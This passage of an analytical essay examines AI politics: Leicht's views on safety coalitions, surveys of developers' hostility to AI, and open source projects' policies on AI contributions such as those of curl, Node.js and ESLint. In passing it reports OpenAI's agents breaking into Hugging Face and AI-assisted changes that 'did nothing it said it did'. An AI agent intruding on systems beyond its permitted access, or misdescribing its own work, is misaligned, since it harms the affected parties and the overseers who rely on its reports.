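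Leicht doubts that the effect can help AI safety at all, because moderate politicians reject a pause and aren't offering a gentler version. That reasoning holds for the Sanders bill but less so for AI risk laws in general. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require much less than a pause, and supporters of such laws could look reasonable next to someone who wants to shut down the data centres.

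### Narrow coalitions

The most practical objection to Leicht is that the backlash exists whether or not safety groups join it, and if they stay away, other people will decide its demands. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* says that the populist movement "is happening regardless" and asks whether anyone can use it to build something better.

Leicht agrees that AI will become a major political issue. In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), he says that before Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez chose a moratorium, safety advocates should have worked out sensible policies for democratic socialists to propose. He also accepts that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs, can't pass without public pressure, and that broad coalitions are good at blocking bills. But he wants rules that need precision, including those on severe risks, kept out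 of campaigns for as long as possible. He admits that this delays the public's say, which troubles him deeply, but argues that elected representatives should have a chance to produce a record for voters to judge.

He originally proposed a set of narrow groups instead, each speaking for one constituency on one issue. His model is Encode, which presents itself as a voice for young people and made progress with legislation against child sexual abuse material. He suggests similar groups for workers and for artists concerned about copyright. Open source maintainers could also form one. After the break-in at Hugging Face, they would have an obvious interest in a law requiring AI companies to report such incidents, and they could support it without taking a position on extinction risk.

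This would avoid the vague slogan and limit the damage if one group behaved badly, but it would not fully avoid accusations of astroturfing. Leicht sees it as an advantage that such groups would not look primarily like safety groups. But if safety donors were secretly funding them, having that revealed could be more embarrassing than an open alliance.

Leicht has since become slightly more open to slowing AI down, but he hasn't changed his mind about who should lead the effort. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, recorded after the Hugging Face break-in, he said that a modest, coordinated slowdown could be good policy. He still doubted that a broad coalition could agree on one. Someone worried about jobs wants companies to stop deploying AI, and might not mind if they kept developing it without releasing it.

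Leicht also says that if companies seem to oppose every compromise, the populist strategy of stirring up public pressure is "a rational reaction" for supporters of regulation, though he expects it to produce worse laws. Part of the industry seems close to that position, judging by the money behind Leading the Future, but Anthropic's funding of the other side suggests that some companies would still accept a deal.

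## How many developers are hostile to AI

Between a fifth and two fifths of the developers who answered the main surveys of 2026 took a negative view of AI, depending on the question. About 7 per cent chose the most negative answer available. These surveys did not use random samples, so developers as a whole could be more or less hostile than this.

### Attitudes to AI tools at work

Since 2023, Stack Overflow has asked developers how favourable they are towards using AI tools in development. The share answering favourably fell from 77 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2024 and 60 per cent in 2025. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) attributed the 2025 drop to frustration with answers that are "almost right, but not quite". In 2026 the share rose to 62 per cent.

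Some of the drop in 2025 may have come from a change in who answered the question about attitudes to AI. Stack Overflow (2025) received 33,662 answers about whether people used AI and 33,412 about their attitude to it, so nearly everyone must have answered both, including people who had no plans to use AI. If the earlier surveys put the attitude question only to people who used AI or planned to, the drop could have happened without anyone changing their mind. About 84 per cent of the 2025 respondents used AI or planned to. If 72 per cent of them were favourable and none of the others were, 60 per cent of all respondents would be favourable.

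The last two years are easier to compare, although Stack Overflow reworded some of the answers.

| Attitude | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very favourable | 22.9% | 31.6% |
| Favourable ("somewhat favourable" in 2026) | 36.8% | 30.4% |
| Indifferent ("neutral" in 2026) | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Unsure | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Unfavourable ("somewhat unfavourable" in 2026) | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Very unfavourable | 9.6% | 6.9% |

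The total share of unfavourable answers rose only slightly, from 20.4 to 21.5 per cent, but the share of the most unfavourable answers fell by more than a quarter. The new labels don't explain this fall, because in 2026 someone with a plainly unfavourable view had to choose between "somewhat" and "very", which should have pushed a few more people into the "very" group. The same change could explain some of the growth in "very favourable" answers.

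A better explanation may be that fewer people who refuse AI answered the survey in 2026. When Stack Overflow (2026) asked about trust, only 74 of 14,304 people chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools". Some non-users probably chose a statement of distrust instead, but others may have skipped the AI questions or left the survey. If so, the 2026 figures mostly reflect how AI users feel and understate hostility among all developers.

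Stack Overflow reports that 71 per cent of people who used AI daily viewed it favourably in 2026, while the other 29 per cent were neutral, unsure or unfavourable.

People learning to code are more likely to be hostile to AI than veteran developers are. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 26 per cent of learners viewed AI unfavourably, compared with 20 per cent of professionals with at least ten years' experience and 19 per cent of those in their first five years. Beginners who have not yet found a job may have more to fear from AI than people who already have one, though the survey did not ask respondents to explain their answers.

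### Did trust really jump to 87 per cent?

Stack Overflow found that 87 per cent of developers have some trust in AI's output. This can't be compared with the previous year's figure, because Stack Overflow replaced the answer options. It describes the result as "a huge increase from 31% last year", but has also given the earlier figure as 29 per cent and 33 per cent.

In 2025, respondents rated their trust in the accuracy of AI tools on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". A third trusted it and 46 per cent distrusted it. In 2026, respondents chose one of six statements instead.

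| Statement in 2026 | Share | Counted as trust? |
|---|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% | Yes |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% | Yes |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% | Yes |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% | No |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% | Yes |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% | No |

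A developer who reads every line an agent writes because they expect mistakes might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 the closest statement is about verifying the output, so Stack Overflow counts them as trusting AI, although their opinion and habits haven't changed.

Counting only the 23 per cent who chose either of the statements about trusting AI for "many tasks" would instead make trust look lower than in 2025, but that comparison is no fairer. The 2026 answers show that most developers' trust is conditional, but not whether it rose.

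### Opinions of AI in general

A second large survey, Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), found much more hostility. Between 5 July and 5 September, 5,463 developers answered questions about their lives and work, including one that asked for their "overall opinion regarding AI" on a nine-step scale. Devographics also runs the long-standing State of JavaScript survey.

| Opinion | Answers | Share |
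|---|---|---|
| 100% negative | 314 | 6.5% |
| Mostly negative | 489 | 10.0% |
| Negative | 660 | 13.6% |
| Slightly negative | 451 | 9.3% |
| Neutral | 530 | 10.9% |
| Slightly positive | 729 | 15.0% |
| Positive | 1,087 | 22.3% |
| Mostly positive | 456 | 9.4% |
| 100% positive | 150 | 3.1% |

Miranda Heath, the researcher who wrote the survey's overview, reports 49 per cent positive and 42 per cent negative answers, but the published counts give 49.8 per cent and 39.3 per cent. A figure of 42 per cent would require about 130 more negative answers. Devographics does not explain the difference, though Heath could have used an earlier version of the data. The counts are safer to use because they add up to the 4,866 answers shown on the chart.

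Heath also calls developers' views "heavily polarised". They are divided, but fewer than one in ten chose either end of the scale, while more than a third were neutral or only slightly to one side. Twice as many people were completely against AI as completely for it.

Several things could explain why 39 per cent were negative here and only 22 per cent in Stack Overflow's survey. The most obvious is that Stack Overflow asked about AI tools at work, while Devographics asked about AI as a whole. A developer who enjoys using Claude Code but hates deepfakes, data centres and the companies behind them could truthfully answer Stack Overflow favourably and Devographics negatively.

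The surveys also used different scales. Stack Overflow's mildest negative answer was "somewhat unfavourable", so a person who felt slightly negative might have answered neutral instead. If everyone who chose "slightly negative" in the Devographics survey had answered neutral, its figure would be 30 per cent, which would roughly halve the gap.

The rest may come from the samples, since Devographics mostly reaches web developers and Stack Overflow reaches a wider range of programmers. Nobody has asked the same group both questions, so it is impossible to say how much each difference matters.

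The Stack Overflow figure is the better guide to how many developers would turn down a coding agent. The Devographics question is more useful for understanding their politics, because people can vote against a technology they find convenient. But neither question is about regulation, and a developer with a negative opinion of AI could want stricter copyright law or no new law at all.

### Who answers these surveys

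People choose whether to take part in the survey, so the uncertainty is much larger than the margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points that a random sample of 14,428 answers would give.

A survey can misstate how many developers are hostile to AI if hostile developers are more or less likely to answer than others. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 developers, or 20 per cent, are hostile. If a tenth of the others answer but only a twentieth of the hostile ones do, the survey collects 80 answers from the others and 10 from hostile developers, so 11 per cent of respondents are hostile. If the hostile developers are angry enough that a fifth of them answer, the figure is 33 per cent. Surveying a million developers would not correct either error if the response rates stayed the same.

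Stack Overflow's survey could overstate or understate developers' hostility to AI. The company recruits respondents mainly through its own channels, and 64 per cent of them said they now visited the site less for simple questions. People who have replaced the site with a chatbot are less likely to see the survey, which would make developers look more hostile than they are. But people who are tired of hearing about AI may give up on a survey that keeps asking about it, which would have the opposite effect.

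Of the 30,903 people who took the 2026 survey, 14,428 (47 per cent) answered the question about their attitude to AI, down from 68 per cent in 2025. If 30 per cent of those who didn't answer in 2026 were hostile, the figure for the whole sample would be 26 per cent, rather than the 22 per cent found among those who answered. It would be 10 per cent if none of them were hostile and 63 per cent if all of them were. Missing answers are much less of a problem for Devographics, because 89 per cent of its respondents gave an opinion of AI. The same two assumptions give 35 and 46 per cent there.

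Comparing years is also risky. According to Waters's *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy*, Stack Overflow analysed 49,009 responses in 2025, so the sample shrank by more than a third in a year. The share of respondents who worked in a one-person organisation rose from about 4 to 10 per cent. Stack Overflow suggests that AI agents are helping people to go into business alone, but the share would also rise if employees of larger firms had stopped answering. Our World in Data points out that in 2026 Stack Overflow stopped asking people whether they were developers by profession and asked only whether writing code was a primary part of their job.

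Weighting can fix some of these problems. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 24,534 developers for its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) and weighted the results by location, employment, programming languages and use of its own products. If a country has twice as many respondents as it should, each of them counts for half. But weighting can't correct for an attitude that nobody has measured in the whole population. If AI's opponents in every country are less likely to answer, the weighted estimate of hostility will still be too low.

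### What developers worry about

The State of Web Dev AI survey, which went further into developers' worries, had 7,258 participants, according to beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026). Its creator, Sacha Greif, said on PodRocket's *What 7,000 developers actually think about AI* that most of them came from a mailing list of about 90,000 people who had taken earlier surveys, and another 10 to 15 per cent came from a popular YouTuber's post. Greif warns that people who already use and care about AI are probably more likely to fill out a survey about it.

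Even allowing for that, use has grown very fast. Greif (2026) reports in *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* that the average share of respondents' code written by AI rose from 28 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent. beSpacific quotes a passage by Greif that gives 56 per cent, but the difference hardly matters because people estimate the share from memory. The share also measures the amount of code rather than its value. On Syntax's *54% AI-Generated and Climbing* (2026), a podcast about web development, the co-host Scott Tolinski put his own share at close to 90 per cent, partly because AI writes so much unnecessary code.

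Respondents rated their happiness with AI at 3.4 out of 5, up only slightly from 3.3 the year before. Seventy-two per cent called it an integral part of their workflow, and seventy per cent agreed that AI is in a bubble but will remain after the bubble pops. That statement combines two claims, so the result doesn't measure how many people believe each one, but few of those who agreed can think the technology is worthless.

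Job loss was the worry respondents chose most often, followed by military use (45 per cent) and environmental damage (40 per cent). The Syntax hosts then mentioned a "takeover", probably by AI slop (the podcast's automatic transcript is garbled here), harm to people's thinking, and rising costs. In a separate list of everyday problems with the tools, inaccurate answers came first and code quality second.

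Neither Greif's article nor the podcast gives a figure for loss of control or human extinction. Either few developers chose those risks or the survey did not offer them. Greif writes that developers usually care more about the code they are about to write than about "doomsday predictions". That fits the rest of the ranking but is not a measurement. The missing figure is the most important gap in the evidence for anyone hoping to recruit developers to a safety coalition.

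The ranking also depended on the news. Greif notes that people filled out the survey while the Pentagon's use of AI was in the headlines, which probably helped military use rank second. Loss of control might rank higher in a survey run today, because Greif's came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and before Coxon resigned in September.

Fear for jobs seems to have grown. In 2025, 64 per cent of Stack Overflow's respondents did not see AI as a threat to their job, down from 68 per cent a year earlier. In *AI usage* (2025), based on a survey by TokyoDev, a job site for developers in Japan, only 19 per cent agreed that AI tools threatened their job security. Greif gave web developers the same statement in 2026 and told PodRocket that most were afraid, including those who had AI write most of their code. The samples are too different to show how large the change was. Of Devographics'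 respondents, 26 per cent also thought they would probably have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control, and nearly one in ten had lost a job to layoffs in the previous nine months.

### Developers and the general public

Developers are probably less hostile to AI than other people. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited, and 37 per cent felt both equally.

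Pew asked about concern, which is not the same as dislike, and did not ask about tools that people had chosen to use, so its negative responses are only loosely comparable with those of developers. The difference in positive responses is more convincing. Half of Devographics' respondents and 62 per cent of Stack Overflow's liked AI or its tools, and different wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap between those figures and Pew's 9 per cent.

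In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known, and it has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. Seventy-one per cent now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

In an Anthropic survey of Americans, 64 per cent worried about losing jobs, 56 per cent about losing the ability to think for themselves, and 52 per cent about misinformation, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*. A rogue AI that destroys civilisation ranked last, but 27 per cent still worried about it. Developers could be more worried than the public, because they have seen agents misbehave, or less worried, because so many of them have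 heard the technology oversold.

### How few votes this is

The United States had about 1.7 million software developers in 2024, according to official estimates, and about 155 million people voted in that year's presidential election. Applying the survey results to these numbers gives a rough idea of how much hostile developers could affect an election.

| Group of developers | Share | Number | Share of 2024 voters |
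|---|---|---|---|
| Very unfavourable to AI tools at work | 6.9% | 117,000 | 0.08% |
| Unfavourable to AI tools at work | 21.5% | 366,000 | 0.24% |
| Negative about AI in general | 39.3% | 668,000 | 0.43% |

The middle row comes to about one voter in 420. The calculation tends to overstate the share because it counts all of these developers as voters, and many programmers in the United States are not citizens. It also assumes that American developers share the views of respondents worldwide. Including people in related jobs, such as data scientists and web designers who write code, would make the group larger, but doubling the number of developers would still leave every row below 1 per cent.

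If voters feel as Pew's respondents do, about 80 million of them are more concerned than excited about AI, which is more than 200 times the number of developers who dislike AI tools. A campaign would gain more votes by persuading 1% of those voters to care about AI risk regulation than by winning over every hostile developer in the country.

Developers are concentrated in certain areas, so they could affect elections in a few places. The 366,000 average about 840 per congressional district, but there are far more in areas with many technology firms, such as Foushee's district in North Carolina, which she held by less than one percentage point in the March primary. Even there, hostile developers could change the result only if they voted together and cared more about AI than about any other issue.

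## What open source projects have done about AI contributions

The rules of open source projects show what developers do about AI when they can decide for themselves. Most projects with a written AI rule accept AI-assisted code, usually on condition that contributors say they used AI and take responsibility for the result. A minority ban AI-assisted code. The maintainers who write these rules worry mainly about their workload, who is responsible for the code, and licences.

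### How many projects have a rule

Most popular projects have no written rule about AI. Hora and Robbes searched the contribution guidelines of 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found AI policies in only 118. Sixty welcomed AI, 32 permitted it without encouraging it, and 26 (2.6 per cent of the 1,000) discouraged it. Not all of those 26 policies were bans. Mastodon's maintainers, for example, write that they "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted contributions.

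Sixty of the 118 policies required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Eighty-eight required a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the code and takes responsibility for it. Four projects told contributors they did not have to disclose anything. The developers of ClickHouse, a database, consider AI a normal tool, like a keyboard.

*The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, found formal policies at 72 of about 86 organisations. RedMonk started with 32 organisations and added others that readers told it about. People are much more likely to report a policy than the lack of one, so the list is a good directory but can't be used to estimate how common policies are.

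Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, looked more closely at why projects adopt such rules. The researchers, at Peking University, started with the 800 repositories with the most stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity. They removed those that were not software, searched the rest for explicit rules on AI contributions, and found 37 projects that had them. They found 30 more by following links in those rules and in the discussions behind them. The 67 projects consisted of 58 repositories and nine larger communities, such as foundations that set rules for many projects. Two of the researchers separately classified every project by the rules in force in February 2026, then settled their disagreements.

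Researchers found three main approaches among 67 projects. Forty accepted AI contributions under special conditions, such as disclosing the use of AI. One of these was llama.cpp, a program for running AI models on one's own computer, whose maintainers allow AI only in an "assistive capacity". Fourteen projects prohibited AI contributions. The other 13 applied their ordinary quality rules whether or not the contributor had used AI.

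The sample included only projects that had written a rule, so the fifth that ban AI is not a fifth of all open source projects. Nearly half were found through links from other projects, which may have overrepresented bans, because maintainers drafting a ban probably cite other bans. The three groups also overlap. Twenty-three of the 67 projects mixed approaches, and about 17 of the 40 that set conditions also excluded some AI contributions outright, such as pull requests written entirely by AI.

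Chiang (2026) reports in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that the tracking site Open Source Says No listed 221 projects on 20 November 2026, 24 of which (11 per cent) banned AI-generated contributions. That is half the share in Hora and Robbes's earlier count, but their figure includes policies that only discourage AI.

### What maintainers complain about

Yang and colleagues sorted the maintainers' reasons into seven concerns.

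| Concern | Typical complaint |
|---|---|
| Code review | A change takes seconds to generate and far longer to check |
| Communication | AI-written descriptions and replies add length without information |
| Bug reports | Long, plausible reports leave out the facts that would help to find the bug |
| Security reports | Invented vulnerabilities interrupt real work, because maintainers investigate security reports first |
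| Rewards | Payments for finding vulnerabilities give people a reason to invent them |
| Origin and licences | Nobody can show where AI-written code came from |
| Platforms | Sites such as GitHub make contributions easy to generate and hard to filter |

Most open source projects' responses to AI contributions are meant to protect maintainers' time. Maintainers of Metasploit, a security testing tool, described AI-assisted changes that were "well-formatted, looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did". FastAPI's maintainers call low-effort AI submissions a denial-of-service attack on human effort, comparing them to attacks that disable a website by flooding it with requests.

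*When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion among 15 maintainers at EuroPython, a conference for Python users. The organisers expected to hear about review time, but the maintainers kept returning to the loss of human contact. Many had enjoyed helping strangers make a first contribution. Now they often could not tell whether a person was behind a contribution. One accused a contributor of using AI, then learned that the person had written the text the night before.

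### Code of unknown origin

QEMU, which lets one kind of computer imitate another, and the operating system NetBSD exclude AI-written code because of where it comes from. QEMU's maintainers decline any contribution they believe includes or derives from AI output, whose legal status they describe as "ill-defined with no generally accepted, settled legal foundation". NetBSD's developers presume AI-written code is "tainted", and nobody may add it without written approval from the project's core team.

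Many projects, including QEMU, rely on the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that contributors sign to certify that they have the right to submit their code. They can sign it if they wrote the code at least partly themselves, based it on work with a suitable licence, or got it unchanged from someone who had already certified it. Suppose an AI agent wrote the nine-line fix for the imaginary calendar program. The user who submits it may have written none of it and cannot say what earlier code the model drew on, and the model cannot certify anything.

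McLean (2026) describes another legal problem in *Humane post-AI policy for live coding software development*. In many countries, AI-generated work may have no copyright holder. The GPL, a common open source licence, relies on copyright to require people who distribute modified versions of a program to share their code on the same terms. McLean's project Strudel, which people use to make music by writing code, declines AI-generated contributions for this reason and to protect its community.

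More accurate models would not resolve these objections. The September ruling in the Copilot case does not resolve them either, because the court did not decide whether a model's output can infringe copyright. QEMU and NetBSD could still relax their rules if courts settled that question, or if someone trained a good model on code with suitable licences.

### Bans that go beyond code

The programming language Zig has a strict no-AI policy, and its maintainers object to AI-written bug reports as well as code. They complained that GitHub's Copilot turned a user's "simple explanation of a bug" into a long monologue containing false information. They eventually moved the project from GitHub to Codeberg, a rival host, where they expected "fewer violations" because the site would not keep offering contributors AI tools. The move caused them some inconvenience, since contributors had to follow the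 project to a new site.

The maintainer of stb, a set of small libraries for the C language, goes further and rejects code or bug reports that anyone has even analysed with AI. Strudel's policy is milder and lets contributors use AI privately as long as they submit none of the output. The makers of Meilisearch, a search engine, ban AI-generated content only in "external contributions", which leaves their own team free to use it. This kind of rule has more to do with whether a project trusts outside contributors than with opposition to AI.

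According to RedMonk, bans began mostly among operating systems and other low-level software, where expert reviewers are scarce, and have since spread to desktop programs and game engines. Many projects with strict rules for code still allow AI in documentation or translations. RedMonk judges that most policies are based more on concerns about quality and reviewers' time than on copyright, though it acknowledges that others might rate them differently.

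Some developers also want a policy to make a statement. Petridis (2026), in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, argues that the point of such policies is to shape social norms. A proposal at the mapping project QGIS, nyalldawson's *Add QEP428*, would replace the project's existing AI policy with a strict "NOT ALLOWED". Bans spare maintainers from debating each contribution on its merits, but they also exclude good contributions.

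### From false reports to too many true ones

The problem can change quickly, as it did for curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that a vast number of other programs rely on. From April 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who found security flaws. According to Chiang, the project confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. In earlier years more than 15 per cent of submissions were real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 the rate fell below 5 per cent.

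Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, blamed much of the fall on AI slop. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he announced the payments would stop on 31 January to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting". Curl never banned AI. Yang and colleagues put it in the group that applies ordinary rules, because its contributors have the same duties on quality and licensing whether or not they use AI.

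By spring the slop reports had almost vanished. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all made with some help from AI, and that they were typically accurate but far too long. Ending the bounty may have helped, but the models were improving at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the change.

The accurate reports have been harder to handle than the false ones. In one week in October, about ten arrived every day. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the project's main maintainers as overloaded and close to their limit. From 26 October, curl required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people could help assess and fix them. This also gives attackers longer to use a flaw before curl releases the fix, a risk that Stenberg regrets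 but sees no way to avoid.

Opponents of AI have advised Stenberg to ignore the reports. He answers that a real flaw endangers curl's users no matter how it was found. He cannot even dismiss reports of trivial flaws, because a reporter whom curl turns away can appeal and have someone else add the flaw to CVE, a public register of vulnerabilities.

In November 2026, curl joined a programme in which Anthropic scans important open source projects. Stenberg thought it worth joining because Anthropic had already found a high-severity flaw in curl. The first email listed 45 suspected vulnerabilities (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Anthropic's analysis rated 44 of them low severity and one medium. By the middle of the month, the curl team had confirmed five and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs (Stenberg 2026, *Daniel's week, November 14, 2026*).

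Pull requests had caused curl little trouble in January, because maintainers looked only at those that had passed about 200 automated checks. By October, the number made with AI was rising steeply, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand what their agents had produced. Stenberg (2026) says in *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026* that curl has limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

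The view that AI mainly produces slop fits the problem curl had in 2025. Curl's maintainers now have good evidence that AI can find real weaknesses in software that much of the internet uses, and attackers can use the same models. This security risk is much closer to the concerns of AI risk regulation than messy pull requests are. Yet the remedies Stenberg proposes in his posts are a smaller queue and more volunteers.

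### A 19,000-line pull request

Node.js runs JavaScript programs on servers, and many companies depend on it. In January 2026 Matteo Collina, a member of its technical steering committee, opened a pull request of about 19,000 lines. It added a virtual file system, which lets a program treat data in memory like files on a disk. Collina disclosed that he had used Claude Code heavily and had reviewed all the changes himself.

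Fedor Indutny, another long-standing contributor, started a petition, *No AI code in Node.js Core*, which asked the committee to vote against allowing AI-assisted development and to reject AI rewrites of the project's core. Yang and colleagues report that more than 80 developers signed. The petition questions whether such code satisfies the DCO but calls that only a small part of the problem. It also objects to how AI companies obtained their training data, warns that new contributors may never learn how Node.js works, and argues that reviewers should not need a paid AI subscription to reproduce a change they are checking.

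Collina's reply, *The DCO Debate* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), describes how he built the feature over Christmas. He chose the design and checked every line, while Claude Code did the repetitive work of writing similar functions, tests and documentation. He says he would never have found the time without it. He compares himself to his grandmother, who made pasta with a machine that only helped her hands. By his account, the objector had drawn a different comparison, saying that copying someone else's licensed code with a computer's copy command is not legal just because the command is a tool.

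Each comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question. The cook owned the flour, and the person using the copy command knows the code is someone else's. Someone using a model may not be able to tell whether its code is new or copied.

The OpenJS Foundation, which is legally responsible for Node.js, said after consulting its lawyers that AI-assisted contributions are compatible with the certificate. Red Hat, a large open source company, had reached a similar view. It argued that signing the certificate has never meant that every line is the contributor's own creative work, and that earlier fears of hidden copyrighted code had mostly proved unfounded. That record is less reassuring about AI, because people who copy code by hand generally know they are doing it, whereas people using AI may not know when its output is copied.

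The size of contributions may have mattered as much as the use of AI. Node Weekly (2026) found that most commenters on a Node.js Reddit forum supported AI but opposed pull requests of more than 10,000 lines. Collina expected the dispute to go to a vote of the steering committee. The petitioners had ethical complaints against the whole AI industry, but even they directed their demands at that committee rather than a legislature.

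### Burnout and the failure of disclosure

*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports an October survey of 234 contributors and maintainers by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many open source projects. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were "low quality or AI-generated", and close to a third on projects with more than 50 contributors. These figures overstate the amount of AI slop, because the phrase covers good AI-assisted changes as well as bad changes made by hand.

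Maintainers of the large projects named burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work, while those of smaller projects named code quality. Large projects have more reviewers, but they reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. Most maintainers agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to take part. However, those who thought new contributors now needed more mentoring outnumbered those who thought they needed less, and extra mentoring adds to the maintainers' work.

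About a third of the projects had a formal policy allowing AI, and one in ten banned it. Bans were therefore a little under a quarter of formal policies, close to the figure from Hora and Robbes. The survey is small and relies on people's own estimates, but unlike the Peking University study, it includes projects without policies.

Three in four maintainers used AI to help check incoming contributions, which means many of those who complain about the volume of AI contributions use AI themselves.

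Disclosure rules are popular, but many contributors who use AI do not disclose it. In a survey by CNCF (2026), a foundation for cloud computing projects, more than half of respondents thought contributors should always have to disclose AI assistance, and another 20 per cent thought they should have to in specific cases. In the Linux Foundation survey, about one in five contributors who used AI never mentioned it.

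The project behind ESLint, a tool that finds mistakes in JavaScript code, began paying outsiders for substantial contributions in 2022 and had paid them $51,180 by the end of 2025. It then decided that AI-generated work did not qualify for payment and asked people to declare it, so disclosure meant giving up the money. Some people declared it and others did not, and as models improved, AI-generated work became harder to tell from human work.

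People whom ESLint's creator, Nicholas Zakas, calls "AI monitors" then began accusing contributors in public, searching the monthly payment reports for offenders and sending Zakas private warnings about particular accounts. In November he ended the payments because the team was tired of trying to work out who had used AI, as he explains in ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026). On the same day ESLint (2026) released a version with speed improvements "made primarily with AI assistance", so the decision was not a rejection of AI itself.

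Projects can also limit how many contributions they receive. By February, GitHub let maintainers accept pull requests only from established collaborators or turn them off altogether. In June it added a cap on how many pull requests each person may have open, and let projects restrict bug reports to collaborators as well. Chiang points out that such limits deal with volume rather than trust. In the attack on the compression tool xz, for example, the malicious code came from an account the project already trusted.

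### When the contributions are good

de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, gives a more hopeful account. Miguel de Icaza maintains a library for building terminals, the text windows in which programmers type commands, and estimates that AI plays some part in 80 per cent of the pull requests he receives. The early AI fixes he saw hid the symptoms of a bug without curing it. Over the past year they have usually landed "in the right ballpark". He is grateful, because users who once sent a complaint now send a working starting point for a fix.

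Before reading a change closely, de Icaza has two AI systems review it. He says they find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. He then passes the findings to the contributor or finishes the work himself. He pays for the AI reviews, which not every volunteer could afford, and he acknowledges that big projects with few core maintainers face a harder problem.

He also describes the harm a strict rule can do. He offered a small, tested bug fix to Godot, a widely used game engine, and said AI had helped make it. Godot's maintainers rejected it under their AI rules. His team has some 60 to 80 other improvements, and he says teams like his now keep useful fixes in their own copies of the code. In his view, which ESLint's experience supports, such rules punish people who are honest about using AI, while others learn to keep quiet.

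The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a policy much closer to what de Icaza wants. According to Adventures in Nodeland, a human must review all AI-generated code, check that its licence is suitable and sign the DCO. An AI agent may not sign it. Contributors add an "Assisted-by" line to the message that accompanies the change, naming the AI tool and model.

Debian, a Linux-based operating system whose developers vote on major questions, provides the most direct evidence of what a large group of developers wants. In August its developers rejected a ban on AI contributions and chose to encourage disclosure without requiring it, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*. Other projects are tightening their rules, including Godot, curl and the programming language Rust, according to Gooding (2026) in *ESLint Ends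 Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*.

### Private rules and public law

These projects could all act without government help. Maintainers can close a pull request, block an account or move to another site, which gives them more power over AI than most employed programmers have. Of the seven concerns that Yang and colleagues found, only the one about origin and licences clearly needs courts or legislators to resolve it.

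Projects' rules on AI contributions are evidence of which problems moved developers to organise, and severe AI risk was not one of them. The rules do not show that maintainers oppose AI risk regulation. A contributor guide is an odd place to set out views on legislation, and someone who writes strict rules for a project may also want strict laws for AI companies.

Some of the rules still resemble AI risk regulation. Both can require disclosure, a responsible human and prior evidence of safety. The maintainers of CloudNativePG, a database tool, say they want to shift "the burden of proof back to the contributor", and that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer. SB 1047 would have shifted the burden similarly by requiring developers of the largest models to test them before release. A maintainer who already expects volunteers to meet this burden might think it reasonable to expect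 the same of a company worth billions.

| | Open source project rules | AI risk regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The person who submits a change | The company that builds the model |
| What they disclose | That they used AI, and sometimes which tool | Safety plans and serious incidents |
| Who checks | Maintainers | Regulators or outside auditors |
| What happens to offenders | A closed pull request or a blocked account | Fines or other legal penalties |
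| Harm in view | Wasted time, faulty code, licence disputes | Mass casualties, loss of human control |

The first row matters most. The kernel's policy and Collina's argument both treat AI as a tool and hold its user wholly responsible. This is close to Ng's view that governments should regulate harmful applications and leave the development of models alone. AI risk regulation instead puts duties on the model's developer, partly because the user may be the attacker, and partly because a model can do harm before it has any outside users, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. A maintainer could hold every contributor fully accountable and, on the same principle, oppose a law that held a model's developer responsible for what other people did with it.

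The maintainers of uv do not allow autonomous agents to contribute, and their stated reason is that someone must understand the work. That is a different concern from losing control of AI, though rules that require a human in the loop may sound like protection against it. Most policies assume that a person is directing the tool. A few projects give instructions to the agents themselves. JabRef, a reference manager, has a file telling agents never to submit code without human review, which works only if the agent follows the instruction.

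Disclosure should also be easier to enforce on AI companies than on contributors. A popular project receives code from thousands of strangers and has no reliable way to tell who used AI. AI risk laws apply to a few known companies. Auditors can inspect their records, and employees can report false statements. ESLint's trouble with undeclared AI is therefore weak evidence that such laws would fail, but legislators could still learn from it. If reporting a safety incident hurts a company more than hiding it does, the company will have the same reason to keep quiet as de Icaza's contributors.

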